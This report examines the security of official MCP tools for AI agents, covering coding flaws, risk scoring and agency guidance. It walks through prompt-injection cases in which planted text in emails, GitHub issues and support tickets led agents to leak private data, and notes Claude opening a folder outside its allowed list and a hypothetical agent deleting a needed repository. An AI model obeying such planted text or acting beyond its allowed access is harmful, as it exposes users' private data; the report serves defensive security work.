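# Security testing, human audit and minimum permissions for official tools used by AI agents

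## What is an official tool, and what happens when an AI agent calls it?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools. A tool is a function that consists of a definition the model reads and code that runs when the model calls it. Tools can search mailboxes, query databases, file tickets, send messages and delete records. An official tool is one that a company publishes for its own service, as GitHub does for its code-hosting site, or one that the platform running the agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT, publishes or endorses. Users are willing to connect official tools to their mail, their code and their employers' files largely because of who publishes or endorses them.

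Agents commonly find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Claude's developer, Anthropic, introduced in November 2024. According to the US National Security Agency's guidance document *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), MCP is now the de facto standard for this. The project that maintains MCP, cited here as Model Context Protocol (2026), counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits when it released the current version in July.

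In MCP, the application in which the agent runs is called the host. It creates a separate client for each MCP server it connects to. A server is a program that offers one or more tools. Some servers run on the user's own machine, like the filesystem server that Claude's desktop application launches. Others run remotely. Model Context Protocol gives the example of Sentry's official server, which runs on Sentry's own platform. A local server may have direct access to the user's computer. A remote server has no such access, but its operator can change its code without the user installing anything.

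The design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) state that a server should receive only the information it needs and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host is responsible for keeping servers apart. The NSA warns that clients can still expose the same messages to several servers.

### One call from start to finish

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's section on tools, uses a weather service as its example. The client first asks the server for its list of tools, and the server returns a definition of each one. The weather tool's definition contains the name `get_weather`, a one-line description in plain English, and an input format with one required field for a city or zip code. A definition can also include an output format and annotations, which are labels the developer sets to describe how the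 tool behaves. The host places the definitions in the model's context, the text the model works from.

Suppose a user asks whether to take a coat in New York. The model compares the request with the definitions, picks `get_weather`, and writes a call consisting of the tool's name and the argument "New York". The definition doesn't include the tool's code, so the model has to choose by the description and cannot check that the code matches it.

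The client sends the call, the code runs, and the server returns a line or two of text, such as "72°F, partly cloudy." The client adds this text to the model's context, which the model uses to choose its next action, either answering the user or making another call. Error messages also go into the context, so if the model requests a flight on a past date, it can correct the date and try again. A server can also pause during a call to request a missing detail or a confirmation from the user. Supabase, a database company, wants to use this feature before running queries that would delete data.

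A person may or may not see any of this happen. The Model Context Protocol specification's page on tools recommends that a human always be able to deny a call. Its overview page requires hosts to obtain the user's explicit consent before any tool runs, but according to the same page, the protocol itself cannot enforce this.

Tool annotations are meant to help a host decide when to ask the user for approval. Four of them describe the tool's behaviour. If the developer sets none of these, the host should assume the tool behaves in the riskiest way.

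| Annotation | What it tells the host | Default | What a host may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged | false | Skip the confirmation if true |
| `destructiveHint` | Whether its changes can destroy something, not just add to it | true | Warn the user first |
| `idempotentHint` | Whether repeating the same call has no further effect | false | Retry after a failure if true |
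| `openWorldHint` | Whether it reaches outside sources or services | true | Scrutinise the output |

In a March post on these labels, Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledged that many servers ship without them and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. A worse problem is that nothing ties an annotation to the code, so whoever runs a server can mark a tool read-only and have it delete files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client was supposed to use a flag it could not trust. The project compromised by making every annotation a hint that clients must treat as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. Who publishes a server therefore matters in practice, because a host may let a "read-only" tool from a trusted publisher run without asking anyone.

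### Whose permissions the tool uses

Unlike the weather tool, a tool that reads mail needs access to someone's account. It usually gets that access through a token, a string that the service accepts in place of a password. The token has scopes, which are named permissions such as reading one repository.

Anthropic calls the MCP connections that users add to Claude "connectors". Through a connector, Claude inherits each user's permissions from the service, so it cannot reach a file that the user cannot open. The exception is a custom connector with a shared credential, which can access everything that credential allows, no matter who is asking.

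GitHub's server has only the access that the user's token allows. GitHub tells users to grant only the permissions they need and to keep separate tokens for separate projects. With older "classic" tokens, GitHub (2026) explains, the server hides any tool that the token's scopes do not cover. With the newer fine-grained tokens, the server lists every tool, and GitHub's own systems refuse calls that the token does not permit. The NSA still includes this server among its examples of real-world problems because users grant it blanket access to both private and public repositories. A user who supplies a broad token exposes everything it covers. Security engineers call that exposure the blast radius, meaning everything an attacker could read, change or destroy by taking over a given tool or agent.

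### How text becomes an instruction

The user's request, the tool definitions and the tool results all reach the model as text in one context. Models act on instructions in that text and cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from those an attacker planted. Prompt injection is text in data, or in a tool definition, that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. When an attacker puts it in a tool's definition, the attack is called tool poisoning, and it can take effect before the agent calls that tool.

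Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's mail, and one message contains an instruction for the assistant to find recent invoices and forward them to an outside address. The mail tool returns the message in full. If the model follows the instruction, it calls the tool once to search for the invoices and again to forward them. Both calls are valid, and the tool works exactly as its developer intended. Researchers have demonstrated this kind of attack with a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that runs code.

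The weather service is a less promising target than email, because an attacker would have to tamper with the forecast, whereas anyone can send an email. `openWorldHint` is meant to mark this difference, and the Model Context Protocol guidance is to treat anything from outside as a possible source of untrusted content. The NSA goes further and advises treating all tool output as untrusted, even from vetted components. It recommends filtering output for hidden instructions, but notes that these can look harmless.

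### The confused deputy

The agent in the mail example made the same mistake as a compiler described in Hardy's 1988 article, *The Confused Deputy*. The compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run) belonged to Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. UT Austin's lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, explain how it happened. The compiler had permission to write to the system's billing file because it recorded how much computing time each job used. Ordinary users did not have that permission, but they could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. A user who named the billing file could make the compiler overwrite it, because the operating system checked only whether the compiler was allowed to write there.

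A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority by someone who lacks that authority. An agent with a user's credentials closely fits this description. The sender of the malicious email has no access to the user's invoices, but the agent does. When the agent makes the call, the mail service checks the token and finds it valid, but the token doesn't show whether the user wanted this message sent.

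Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, applies the term to agents in this way and attributes the problem to a gap in MCP. A host learns which tools exist from the server, typically offers all of them to the model, and has no standard step for deciding which ones to allow. Metere wanted to connect an agent to Google's servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive, but objected that the obvious way of doing so would give the model every tool on them, including any that could empty a mailbox. Metere works for the company whose product the paper describes, so the paper's case for that product deserves some caution. The gap is easy to confirm, however, because the MCP specification leaves such restrictions to the host.

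Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* also uses the term in a narrower sense, in which the deputy is a server that relays requests to another company's service. The attacker exploits the user's earlier consent to gain access in the user's name. The broader sense, with the agent as deputy, applies to any tool that acts on an account.

### What "official" establishes

Some official tools come from the platform itself. Anthropic, for instance, lists its own connectors in Claude's directory alongside those of other developers. In such cases the platform controls both the agent's host and the tool. It can be hard to tell from outside whether a tool comes from the platform. Anthropic has described connectors to Google, Microsoft and Slack as "first-party", while Google also operates its own Gmail server.

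Companies such as GitHub, Sentry and Google make other official tools for their own services. Each company knows its service well and already holds the user's data there, but it cannot control which agent calls the tool or which other tools that agent has at the same time.

Official tools also include those that an outside developer writes and a platform lists. OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* invites outside developers to submit apps for review before listing, and Anthropic screens outside connectors and labels them by how closely it has reviewed them. A service company's own server can also appear in such a directory. The developer, rather than the platform, runs the tool after it is listed and can change it later.

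In each case, the label establishes who made the tool or who agreed to list it. The official MCP Registry, a central catalogue of public servers backed by Anthropic, GitHub and Microsoft, clearly shows the limits of this. Publishers must prove that they control a GitHub account or an internet domain to publish under its name, according to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*. The registry's maintainers leave code scanning to others. Under Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, they remove only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers. These categories do not cover a server published in good faith that has a serious security hole.

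Proof of origin is still useful because it stops an impostor from publishing in the registry under GitHub's name and gives users someone to hold responsible. But it is not evidence that the code is sound. Anthropic writes that even its own "Verified" label, which involves more checking than the registry does, "isn't a security audit". Knowing the publisher also would not have helped in the mail example, where the tool was not malicious and had no bug.

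### Who can act on the risk

Only the developer can repair a flaw in the tool's code. Under the specification, server developers must validate inputs, control access, limit how often clients can call a tool, and sanitise what it returns. The platform decides which tools to list, when to ask the user for confirmation and what to log.

An organisation that deploys an agent can restrict what the agent's tools do. On Claude's business plans, an owner can set a connector's actions to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", and individual users cannot override the choice. Allowing searches but blocking outgoing mail would have stopped the attack on the invoices even after the model had been deceived. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* describes a directory that gives administrators central control over apps. Users choose which accounts to connect and, if the host prompts them, whether to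 allow a call. They usually have the least information: a name, a description and a list of requested permissions.

Security testing means examining a tool's code and definitions, and running the tool in isolation, to find flaws before release. In a human audit, a person reviews the tool's code, behaviour and permissions and can refuse to release it. Minimum permissions follow the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. For example, an agent that summarises mail can read messages but not send them.

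## How have official tools gone wrong?

Official tools from Anthropic, GitHub, Google, Asana and others have failed mostly through ordinary coding mistakes and overly broad permissions. In nearly all the documented cases, a researcher found the problem and demonstrated what an attacker could do. Asana's server, however, may have shown real customers' data to other companies for a month, although no attacker was involved.

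Many of these flaws have a severity score out of 10 and a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue of software flaws.

### Coding flaws

Anthropic's filesystem server lets an agent read, write and list files on the user's computer. Whoever sets it up names the folders the agent may use, and the server is supposed to block access to everything else. *EscapeRoute* describes two ways to bypass that limit, which Beber found in March 2025 for the security company Cymulate.

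The first was that the server checked only whether the requested path began with the same characters as an allowed one. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server*, an independent account of the same flaw, gives the example of a user who allowed the folder `/mnt/finance/data` and so also allowed access to `/mnt/finance/data-archived` beside it.

The second flaw involved symbolic links, which are entries in a folder that point to a file somewhere else. The server checked where a link led and raised an error if the destination was out of bounds. But the code that handled the error ran a fallback check, meant for files that did not exist yet, which looked only at the folder holding the link. Using both flaws, Beber could read and write files far outside the allowed folders, and he got the computer to launch a program of his choice (the calculator) at the next login. During the tests,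 Claude opened a folder missing from its allowed list, and only afterward noticed this and commented that it might be a security vulnerability.

Anthropic released a patch on 1 July 2025, three months after Beber's report. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) advises users to upgrade to the patched version, 2025.7.1.

Anthropic's git server had a similar weakness. Git records the history of a set of files, called a repository. A user could set the server to use one repository when starting it, but the server never checked the agent's requests against that setting. A researcher at Cyata, a company that sells security software for agents, noticed this just by reading the code, according to Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*. Another tool on the server could turn any folder into a repository, which made the files in it readable too. A third flaw allowed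 a request to overwrite files.

An attacker could have exploited all of this through prompt injection, without access to the user's computer. The git server alone could delete files or load private ones into the model's context, but could not send them anywhere. When the agent also had the filesystem server, Cyata's team combined the two to run their own code on the machine, although neither server was meant to run programs.

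Anthropic at first marked the report as informative. It reopened the case after a second report demonstrated code execution, and finished the fixes in December 2025, almost six months after Cyata first wrote. It removed the riskiest tool, which created repositories. NIST's *CVE-2025-68143 Detail* explains that the server was intended to work only on existing repositories, so it didn't need this tool. The other two flaws are rated high (8.1 and 7.1) on the older version of the severity scale and medium (6.4 and 6.3) on the newer one (The Hacker News, 2026).

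Users of both servers could apply least privilege by naming one folder or one repository. The limit failed because the tool itself had to enforce it.

The flaw with the highest score among these cases, 9.4, was in Anthropic's MCP Inspector, which developers use to test servers they are building. The Inspector includes a proxy, a go-between program that starts servers by running commands on the developer's machine. Before version 0.14.1, the proxy did not check who was sending it commands. Lumelsky (2025), in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, showed that a website could send them through the developer's browser. A developer who opened a malicious page while the Inspector was running could lose control of the whole computer. Some may not have known it was running, because a command in the official quick-start guide launched it automatically.

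INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, records this flaw, CVE-2025-49596, as critical. One researcher reported it to Anthropic in March 2025, and Lumelsky's company, Oligo Security, reported it in April. Since the fix, the proxy has required a secret token for each session and rejected requests from unfamiliar websites. Lumelsky demonstrated the attack on a test setup but found copies of the Inspector exposed to the internet. The NSA cites the case as a well-known kind of weakness that came back because basic security was neglected in AI toolchains. The flaw especially matters for official tools because an attacker who controls a developer's machine could alter a server before its release.

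Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports the same type of flaw in servers from Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. The servers took a web address, or part of one, from an agent and sent a request there without checking where it led. Whoever steered the agent could make the server contact systems inside the organisation's network that outsiders cannot reach. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery. It is another confused deputy problem, in which the server's authority comes from its position inside the network.

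Google's flaw, CVE-2026-14540, was in its MCP Toolbox for Databases and had a severity score of 8.0. Google fixed it by adding lists of allowed and blocked network addresses, among other checks. JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching pages. One checked each address against a list of approved sites, but the other fetched any address the caller supplied. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon Web Services project that never fetched addresses supplied by callers, so a review of the original project would not have revealed the problem.

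An independent researcher, Syed Anas Mohiuddin, reported all five flaws. In May he had predicted that teams with no code or owner in common would make the same mistake. The five flaws support his prediction, but they don't show how common the mistake is, because he was looking for it. Much of Stanciuc's account relies on Mohiuddin's word, although Google confirmed its own flaw in a public advisory that credits him. According to Mohiuddin, five US federal servers, including one for veterans' claims, still have open findings.

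A flaw in shared code can affect developers who made no mistake themselves. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) describes such a flaw in the official Python kit for writing MCP software. A malicious server could redirect the exchange through which a client gets access to an account, and steal the credentials. The kit's maintainers fixed the flaw in versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0, but programs built on older versions still need to be updated.

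### Planted text that steered a sound tool

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how researchers Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner got an agent to publish private data through GitHub's official server without needing a coding flaw.

The researchers used a demonstration GitHub account with one public repository and several private ones. Anyone on GitHub can post an "issue", such as a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers posted one with hidden instructions for an agent. They then connected Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to the account and asked it to look at the open issues, as any project owner might.

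The agent fetched the issues and followed the planted instructions. It read the private repositories and copied what it found into a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's files. The pull request was on the public repository, so anyone could read the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

GitHub's server worked as intended throughout, using a valid token to read issues and files and open a pull request. Invariant Labs concluded that this was "not a flaw in the GitHub MCP server code" and that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server. The server cannot detect that a stranger's bug report prompted the agent to open the private repositories.

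A user could have stopped the attack. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, and a request to read a private repository would have looked odd during a review of public bug reports. But according to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, the researchers suspect that many users choose "always allow", and those users are no longer asked to confirm.

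Invariant Labs also found that many off-the-shelf prompt-injection detectors missed the attack. The company sells a competing product, so it had an interest in that result. The demonstration used a 2025 model and doesn't show how often a current model would follow the same text, but the path from a public issue to a private file exists whichever model the agent runs on.

In August 2025 GitHub began scanning tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens, citing prompt injection as a reason. This helps protect one valuable target, but it would probably not have caught the leak in the demonstration, because a salary or a plan to move abroad doesn't look like a token.

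A month after the GitHub demonstration, researchers at Cato Networks demonstrated a similar attack using the official server of Atlassian, whose products companies use to handle support requests. An outsider submits a support ticket with hidden instructions. When an employee asks an agent to deal with the ticket, the agent follows those instructions with the employee's access. It can then copy internal data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about these attacks, presented the case as a familiar one.

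Atlassian had released the server only the month before. In a note to customers, the company described it as a trusted server for experimenting with the technology. It also called the use of agents with its products "a customer-elected action" and suggested precautions, which leaves much of the work of preventing such attacks to the organisations that connect an agent.

### Permissions wider than the task

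The planted text on GitHub would have done little if the agent could have opened only the public repository. The user wanted it to look at some bug reports on one project, but it had access to every private project in the account. In the Atlassian case, the agent similarly read a message from an outsider while it had an employee's access to internal records.

No tool was malicious or compromised in the demonstration by Invariant Labs, but the NSA blames "malicious or compromised tools" for moving private content into public repositories. The NSA also objects to this broad access, but a user who read only its description of the leak might conclude that a genuine copy of GitHub's server was safe to connect with full access.

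Besides narrower permissions, Invariant Labs proposed a rule limiting an agent to one repository per session. If the agent had read from the public repository, the rule would block calls to a private one, even if the agent's token covered both. The user could still work on the private repository in a separate session, but the agent could no longer do legitimate work across two projects at once, such as copying a fix from one to the other.

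Excess permissions also make coding flaws worse. If the filesystem server ran under an ordinary user's account, Beber could reach that user's files, but if it ran under an administrator's, he could have taken over the whole system. He notes that people often give such software elevated privileges for convenience.

### Data shared between customers

On 1 May 2025 Asana, which makes software for managing work, released an MCP server that let customers ask a chat assistant about their own projects and tasks. On 4 June it found a bug that could have shown one organisation's data to users in another. UpGuard (2025), a security company that published parts of Asana's notice to customers, writes that the bug appears to have been present since the launch.

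Asana took the server offline and fixed the code, then notified customers on 16 June. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that, by Asana's count, the flaw affected about 1,000 customers. The company also reset every connection to the server, so each customer had to decide whether to reconnect. In a quarterly filing later that year, Asana acknowledged to investors that the flaw had potentially exposed some customers' data to others.

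SANS's *NewsBites*, a newsletter from a security training organisation, attributes the exposure to incomplete access control. The server limited users to the types of data their permissions allowed but did not fully check whose data it was, so they could also see those types of data in other customers' accounts.

Asana said the exposure did not result from a hack, and UpGuard found no indication that anyone had viewed another customer's data. But Asana asked customers to review what they had retrieved and delete anything that belonged to someone else, so it evidently could not rule this out. An agent may include another company's task in a summary, and the reader might not realise where it came from. SANS therefore advised customers to check AI-generated summaries as well as access logs.

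### What could have stopped these failures

A simple test would have caught most of the coding flaws, but catching the cases of planted text would have required testing more than the server's code.

| Official tool | What might have caught the problem before release | What might have limited the harm in use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's filesystem server | Requesting a neighbouring folder, and a link that leads outside | An operating-system account that can open only the allowed folders |
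| Anthropic's git server | Requesting a second repository; asking whether each tool is necessary | The same kind of account; keeping the filesystem server out of the same agent |
| MCP Inspector | Sending the proxy a command without logging in | Running it on an isolated machine |
| Google's and JPMorgan's servers | Supplying an address inside the network | A firewall between the server and internal systems |
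| GitHub's and Atlassian's servers | Testing a complete agent on text with planted instructions | Access to less private data; a person who checks each call |
| Asana's server | Using two test customers, each requesting the other's data | Little on the customer's side, short of not connecting |

These tools came from reputable companies. Anthropic created MCP, and other developers study its filesystem and git servers as reference implementations. Having an official source did help after someone found a flaw, because researchers knew whom to contact and users knew where to get the fixed version. But that benefit can end when maintainers leave. The NSA points out that many popular servers from the MCP project are no longer actively maintained.

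It is also hard to tell whether attackers have exploited these weaknesses. The researchers describe demonstrations and Asana describes an accident, but real attacks may have gone unrecorded. The NSA warns that many MCP implementations keep minimal logs or none. Even a good log might not reveal an attack, because an agent following planted instructions can make calls that look just like the user's work.

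Of these cases, only the flaw in the Python kit required a malicious server. In the others, the tool was genuine and its developer meant well, so a search for malicious tools would have found nothing.

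## How are a tool's risks assessed before it is tested?

A risk assessment is a written judgement of what harm a tool could do, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. It comes before testing because it determines what the testers look for. For example, asking where strangers' text can reach the agent can lead a tester of GitHub's server to plant a bug report in a public repository. Examining only the server's code would give the tester no reason to try this. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out a sequence in which an assessor asks what could go wrong and what is unacceptable, turns the answers into requirements with thresholds, and uses the test results to decide whether to deploy the system or block it.

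The developer, the platform and the organisation deploying the agent can each assess a tool, and may reach different results. The developer knows the code but not the accounts that customers will connect, while the organisation knows its accounts but may never have seen the code.

### The steps, with an invented server

Suppose a code-hosting company publishes an official MCP server with three tools. One reads files and issues, one comments on issues, and one deletes repositories. A small firm wants to connect the server to an agent that has no other tools. The firm's account holds one public repository and 40 private ones.

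The assessor first lists each tool and the data and accounts it can reach. Here the list is short, because all three tools use one token, which covers all 41 repositories. Larger organisations may not know what they have connected. The NSA recommends that they keep an inventory of every deployed agent and tool, with its version, patch history and known security concerns.

Next, the assessor marks where untrusted text enters. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists many such places, including web pages, emails, code comments, calendar descriptions, database records and the output of other tools. It recommends treating any deployment that mixes untrusted content with instructions and private data as high risk, unless strong controls keep them apart. In the example, strangers' text enters through issues on the public repository. Only staff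 can write to the private repositories, but they might copy in an outside file containing planted instructions.

The assessor then classifies each action as reading, writing, destroying or sending outside. Some tools belong to more than one class. Commenting on a private repository is writing, but using the same tool on the public repository sends text outside, where anyone can read it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a finer scale of twelve classes, from reading up to actions that increase the agent's own powers, such as creating other agents or giving them credentials. Under this proposal, an organisation lists both the actions it permits and those it prohibits.

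The next step is to estimate likelihood and impact. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for judging agents' actions, separates the severity of a harm from its scale, so a leaked password is equally severe whether one person or a thousand people receive it. It also distinguishes technical reversibility, whether someone can restore the data, from practical reversibility, whether anyone can undo the consequences. For example, the firm could delete a leaked comment in seconds but could not retrieve copies that readers had made.

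*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a proposal for insuring agents, scores actions by how irreversible they are. Reading scores 0.00 because it changes nothing, a deletion that someone can restore scores 0.70, an external message 0.80 and a permanent deletion 1.00. On this scale, a public comment is harder to undo than the deletion of a repository if the code-hosting company keeps deleted repositories for 30 days. Scoring reading at zero makes sense for an insurer counting damage action by action, but reading is also how private data and an attacker's instructions reach the agent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* partly accounts for this, noting that the data a read-only agent can reach may materially raise its risk.

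Likelihood is harder to rate than impact. An attacker can easily post an issue, but before testing nobody knows how often this particular model would follow instructions in it. The ratings below are therefore provisional, and they treat each tool as if it were the agent's only one.

| Tool | Likelihood of misuse | Impact | Can the firm undo the harm? | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Medium: anyone can plant text in a public issue, but the model may ignore it | Low: the agent can show private text only to the user | No outside harm to undo | Low |
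| Comment | Low: without the read tool, the agent sees no strangers' text | Low: a false or embarrassing comment in the firm's name | Partly | Low |
| Delete | Low: for the same reason | High: the loss of up to 41 repositories | Yes, for 30 days | Medium |

### Reading and commenting together

An agent that can only read might follow a planted instruction and open the private repositories, but it cannot pass on what it finds. An agent that can only comment has no access to private text. With both tools, the agent can read a stranger's issue, open the private repositories as the issue instructs, and paste their contents into a public comment where the stranger can read them. The likelihood is medium, the impact is high and the firm cannot undo the leak, so the combination deserves a high rating. Invariant Labs' demonstration on GitHub worked the same way, except that the agent leaked the data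 in a pull request instead of a comment.

Reading also makes deletion more dangerous. Once the agent can see strangers' issues, one of them can ask it to delete a repository.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves the general point. The proof describes a system by its capabilities and by rules in which several capabilities together produce another. For the code-hosting server, the rule is that reading private repositories and commenting in public together produce a leak. Spera's term for everything a set of capabilities can eventually produce is its closure:

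- closure of {read} = {read}
- closure of {comment} = {comment}
- closure of {read, comment} = {read, comment, leak}

Neither capability leads to the forbidden result alone, but the two together do. Checking each part separately therefore cannot guarantee that the whole is safe. Spera acknowledges that the counterexample is deliberately minimal and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The more practical contribution is a fast method for computing the closure of a given set of tools. A provisional patent covers Spera's methods. The computation works only if someone has written the rules first, so it will not warn assessors of a leak they have not thought of.

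The assessor also has to repeat the assessment whenever the agent gains a tool, even one from another company. If the firm later connected an email server, the agent could leak the private repositories by email without using the comment tool.

### Choosing the tests and accepting the remaining risk

The assessor uses the ratings to choose which tests to request, and should decide in advance which results will block the release. For the delete tool, a tester can delete a trial repository and restore it, and the release stops if anything is missing. For the read tool, the tester can request a repository that the token does not cover, and the release stops if the server returns any of it.

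Testing for the leak requires running the whole agent. The tester puts an invented password in a private repository, plants an instruction in a public issue and asks the agent to summarise the open issues. If the password appears in a public comment, the release stops. A model can respond differently each time, so the assessor also has to set the number of runs. If the agent leaked the password in 3% of runs, a tester would still see no leaks in 100 runs about one time in twenty.

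Some risk will remain after the tests, and a named person has to accept it. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose a procedure for financial institutions in which the head of the business line rates an agent's potential impact and the chief risk officer countersigns the rating. The second signature helps because the person who wants the agent has a reason to rate its impact low. In the small firm, the head of development might propose the connection and a director might sign for it. The signature should cover a specific server version, account and set of other tools, since a change in any of them can change the risk.

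### What numerical scores assume

Many assessors prefer a number to a word like "medium", and a common way to get one is a weighted sum. The assessor rates several factors, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a rating and each w is its weight. The formula assumes that raising one rating adds the same amount to the score regardless of the other ratings. This assumption is false in the code-hosting example, where the risk added by the comment tool depends on whether the agent can read private repositories.

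Suppose low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, with equal weights. The server scores 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. If the firm removes the delete tool, the score falls to 2, but the agent can still leak the private repositories. A server that could only delete would also score 2, although the firm could restore anything the server deleted.

*MCPThreatHive* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) rates threats to MCP systems with a weighted sum. The default weights are 0.35 for the severity of the impact, 0.30 for the attack's success rate, 0.20 for how long its effects persist and 0.15 for how easy it is to carry out. Direct prompt injection scores 0.300 + 0.255 + 0.150 + 0.150 = 0.855. The formula multiplies this by 1.20, because the attack targets the model's reasoning, and converts it to a scale with a maximum of 10. The final score is 10, which is rated "Critical".

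Shen and colleagues provide a multiplier of 1.15 for attacks that chain several tools. This improves slightly on a plain sum. With that multiplier alone, a threat with a base score of 0.60 gets a final score of 6.9, just under the 7.0 threshold for "High". The multiplier also helps only after someone has recognised the threat as a chain. Scanners that add up capabilities have a similar weakness. The scanner from *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) rated 92.3% of a set of poisoned tools as low risk.

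Narayanan and Nagaraj object to sums for the opposite reason, which is that a long list of harmless tools can outweigh one dangerous tool. They cap the total that tools can contribute to an agent's score and prove that adding tools can never by itself move an agent into a higher risk tier. The cap solves the problem they describe, but their tool score depends only on how many tools fall into each severity class, so it cannot distinguish a pair of tools that leaks data from a pair that doesn't.

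Another common formula multiplies likelihood by impact. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) applies it to weaknesses in the code of open-source MCP servers, using ratings from two public catalogues, one of software weaknesses and one of attack patterns. It drops any weakness that the catalogues don't rate. The catalogues describe weaknesses in general and contain nothing about the account a firm has connected. GitHub's server had no coding flaw in the Invariant Labs demonstration, so this method would have had nothing to score.

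Rules that forbid specific combinations can catch risks that a summed score misses. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) defines ten forbidden combinations for agent skills, which are add-ons that extend what an agent can do. One rule flags any combination that can both read files and send data out over the network, even if each part looks harmless. Such rules also flag many useful agents, because ordinary jobs often involve both reading and sending data. Someone still has to judge whether the files are private and whether a stranger can influence the agent. Scores are reasonable for deciding which of several hundred tools to examine first, but a forbidden combination should block release regardless of the score.

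### What the security agencies advise

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, announced guidance on AI agents issued jointly with the NSA and the cybersecurity agencies of the other Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom). The guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, as in the steps above. It sorts the risks into five categories, all of which apply to the code-hosting example.

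| Category | What can go wrong | In the code-hosting example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker borrows its authority | The token covers 40 private repositories when the task concerns one public one |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure, or a component has had no proper review | The system checks permissions at start-up and never again |
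| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or an attacker manipulates it | Asked to tidy up, the agent deletes an old repository that the firm still needs |
| Structural | A fault spreads through connected agents and tools | A second agent treats a planted comment as fact |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish why something happened | The log shows a valid comment but not the issue that prompted it |

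The agencies advise organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this advice rules out connecting the firm's account as it stands, although an agent limited to the public repository might qualify. The advice also rules out many of the tasks official tools are meant for, such as reading a company's mail or customer records.

The agencies also explain why a single permission check becomes outdated. A check at start-up happens before the agent has decided what to do, so it cannot account for the situation in which the agent later uses the permission. If the system doesn't check again at each call, an attacker who takes over a component can exploit the earlier approval. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation adds an outside company's scheduling component to an agent that handles support tickets, and grants it broad access at start-up.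 An attacker compromises the component and, because the agent still relies on the stored approval, reaches account-management functions that should have required a new check for every request. Lists of permitted resources also go out of date. In another scenario, about procurement, other agents gradually come to trust one whose permissions nobody has reviewed since its launch.

The tool itself can also change. The NSA warns in its own MCP guidance, published the same month, that a server the user already trusts can often gain new capabilities or access to new data without requiring anyone's approval. An assessment of the code-hosting server, for example, would be out of date as soon as the company added a fourth tool.

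The assessor can also draw the boundaries using the NSA's guidance, which recommends placing agents, tools, models and users in separate trust zones, each with its own assumptions and controls, so that a privileged system does not automatically accept whatever a less trusted one passes to it. The NSA also recommends grouping tools by the kind of data they handle. Tools for public data, such as weather reports, can share a zone, while tools that handle health or financial records belong in a separate, more tightly controlled one. For private data, the NSA prefers a server that the organisation runs locally and a filter on outgoing connections.

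In the code-hosting example, the public repository and the 40 private ones would belong in different zones. Because the single token spans both, the assessor would have noticed the leak before anyone rated the tools. The six agencies similarly call the traditional analysis of separate components "insufficient" for agents and recommend methods that examine the whole system.

### When assessment becomes a legal duty

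Both documents are advisory. The six agencies describe their guidance as general material, and the NSA provides its own "as is", without warranties.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will make risk assessment compulsory for some tools from 11 December 2027. Article 13 requires the manufacturer of a hardware or software product to assess its cybersecurity risks, document the assessment and update it throughout the product's required support period, normally at least five years. The assessment must cover the product's intended purpose, its reasonably foreseeable uses and its conditions of use, including the assets that need protection. For a server published for agents, the foreseeable uses would very likely include an agent reading a public issue.

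The reporting part of the Act already applies. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms that since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of either.

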